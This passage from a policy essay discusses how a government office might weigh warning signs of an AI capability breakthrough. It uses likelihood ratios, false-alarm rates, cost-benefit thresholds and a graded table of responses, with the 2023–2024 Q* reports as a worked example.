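A good second sign is one that would be unlikely if the first had an innocent cause. Lightman describes such a pair in the Sequoia interview. A model trained with the new method scored higher in mathematics than any of the team's specialised systems. The team also read its reasoning and found that it identified mistakes, went back and tried another approach. Memorised answers could have explained the score but not this behaviour. Together, the two observations convinced Lightman, who had doubted that such a model would ever behave this way.

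An office that counted only the signs it saw would be too easily alarmed, because missing signs are evidence too. If a sign appears in 60% of cases with a breakthrough and 20% without, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 40% ÷ 80%, or 0.5, which would lower the chance of a breakthrough from 11% to about 6%.

Watching many signs creates a similar problem. If an office follows ten independent signs and each gives a false alarm in 10% of years without a breakthrough, at least one will give a false alarm in 65% of those years, at least two in 26%, and at least three in 7%. The office should therefore decide in advance which combinations of signs matter.

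### The costs of false alarms and misses

An office should act when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

chance of a breakthrough × harm the action would prevent > cost of the action

If repeating a test costs $50,000 and would help prevent $100 million of harm from a breakthrough, it is worth doing when the chance of a breakthrough is above 0.05%. Temporarily halting a company's work might cost $1 billion. With an 11% chance of a breakthrough, that would be worthwhile only if halting prevented more than about $9 billion of harm when a breakthrough was real. These figures are illustrative, and people who think a breakthrough could lead to human extinction would put the harm far higher.

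Even they have reason to try less disruptive steps before a halt. A few days of testing could move an 11% chance much closer to 0% or 100%, and a warning months ahead leaves time for that. Repeated halts over false alarms would also make developers less cooperative and later warnings less credible. The case for testing first is weaker if the final stage could take only days, as Byrnes thinks possible, because the tests might finish too late.

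The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response. One said that red lines could hold back beneficial work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Another noted that the more precisely a limit is defined, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. Five clearly preferred transparency rules. These objections apply less to responses that begin with questions and escalate only as evidence accumulates.

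| Evidence | Illustrative chance of a breakthrough | Response it could justify | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 11% | Question the developer, repeat a public test | A few days of staff time |
| Two independent signs | 27% | Demand documents, test the model in confidence | The developer's time, some risk to trade secrets |
| Three independent signs | 52% | Place evaluators in the company, tighten security around the method, prepare emergency powers | Serious disruption, a greater risk of leaks |
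| Government staff reproduce the gain | Above 90% | Short, renewable limits on release or on larger training runs | Delayed products, a lost lead over rivals |

On this scale, the Q* reports of November 2023 justified asking OpenAI what the system could do and how much compute it used. The internal document justified requesting test results in July 2024. Stopping the project over the first rumour would have been too drastic, since the advance proved gradual enough for outsiders to follow. Waiting until September 2024 to act would have wasted ten months, enough time to prepare tests but probably not to pass a new law.
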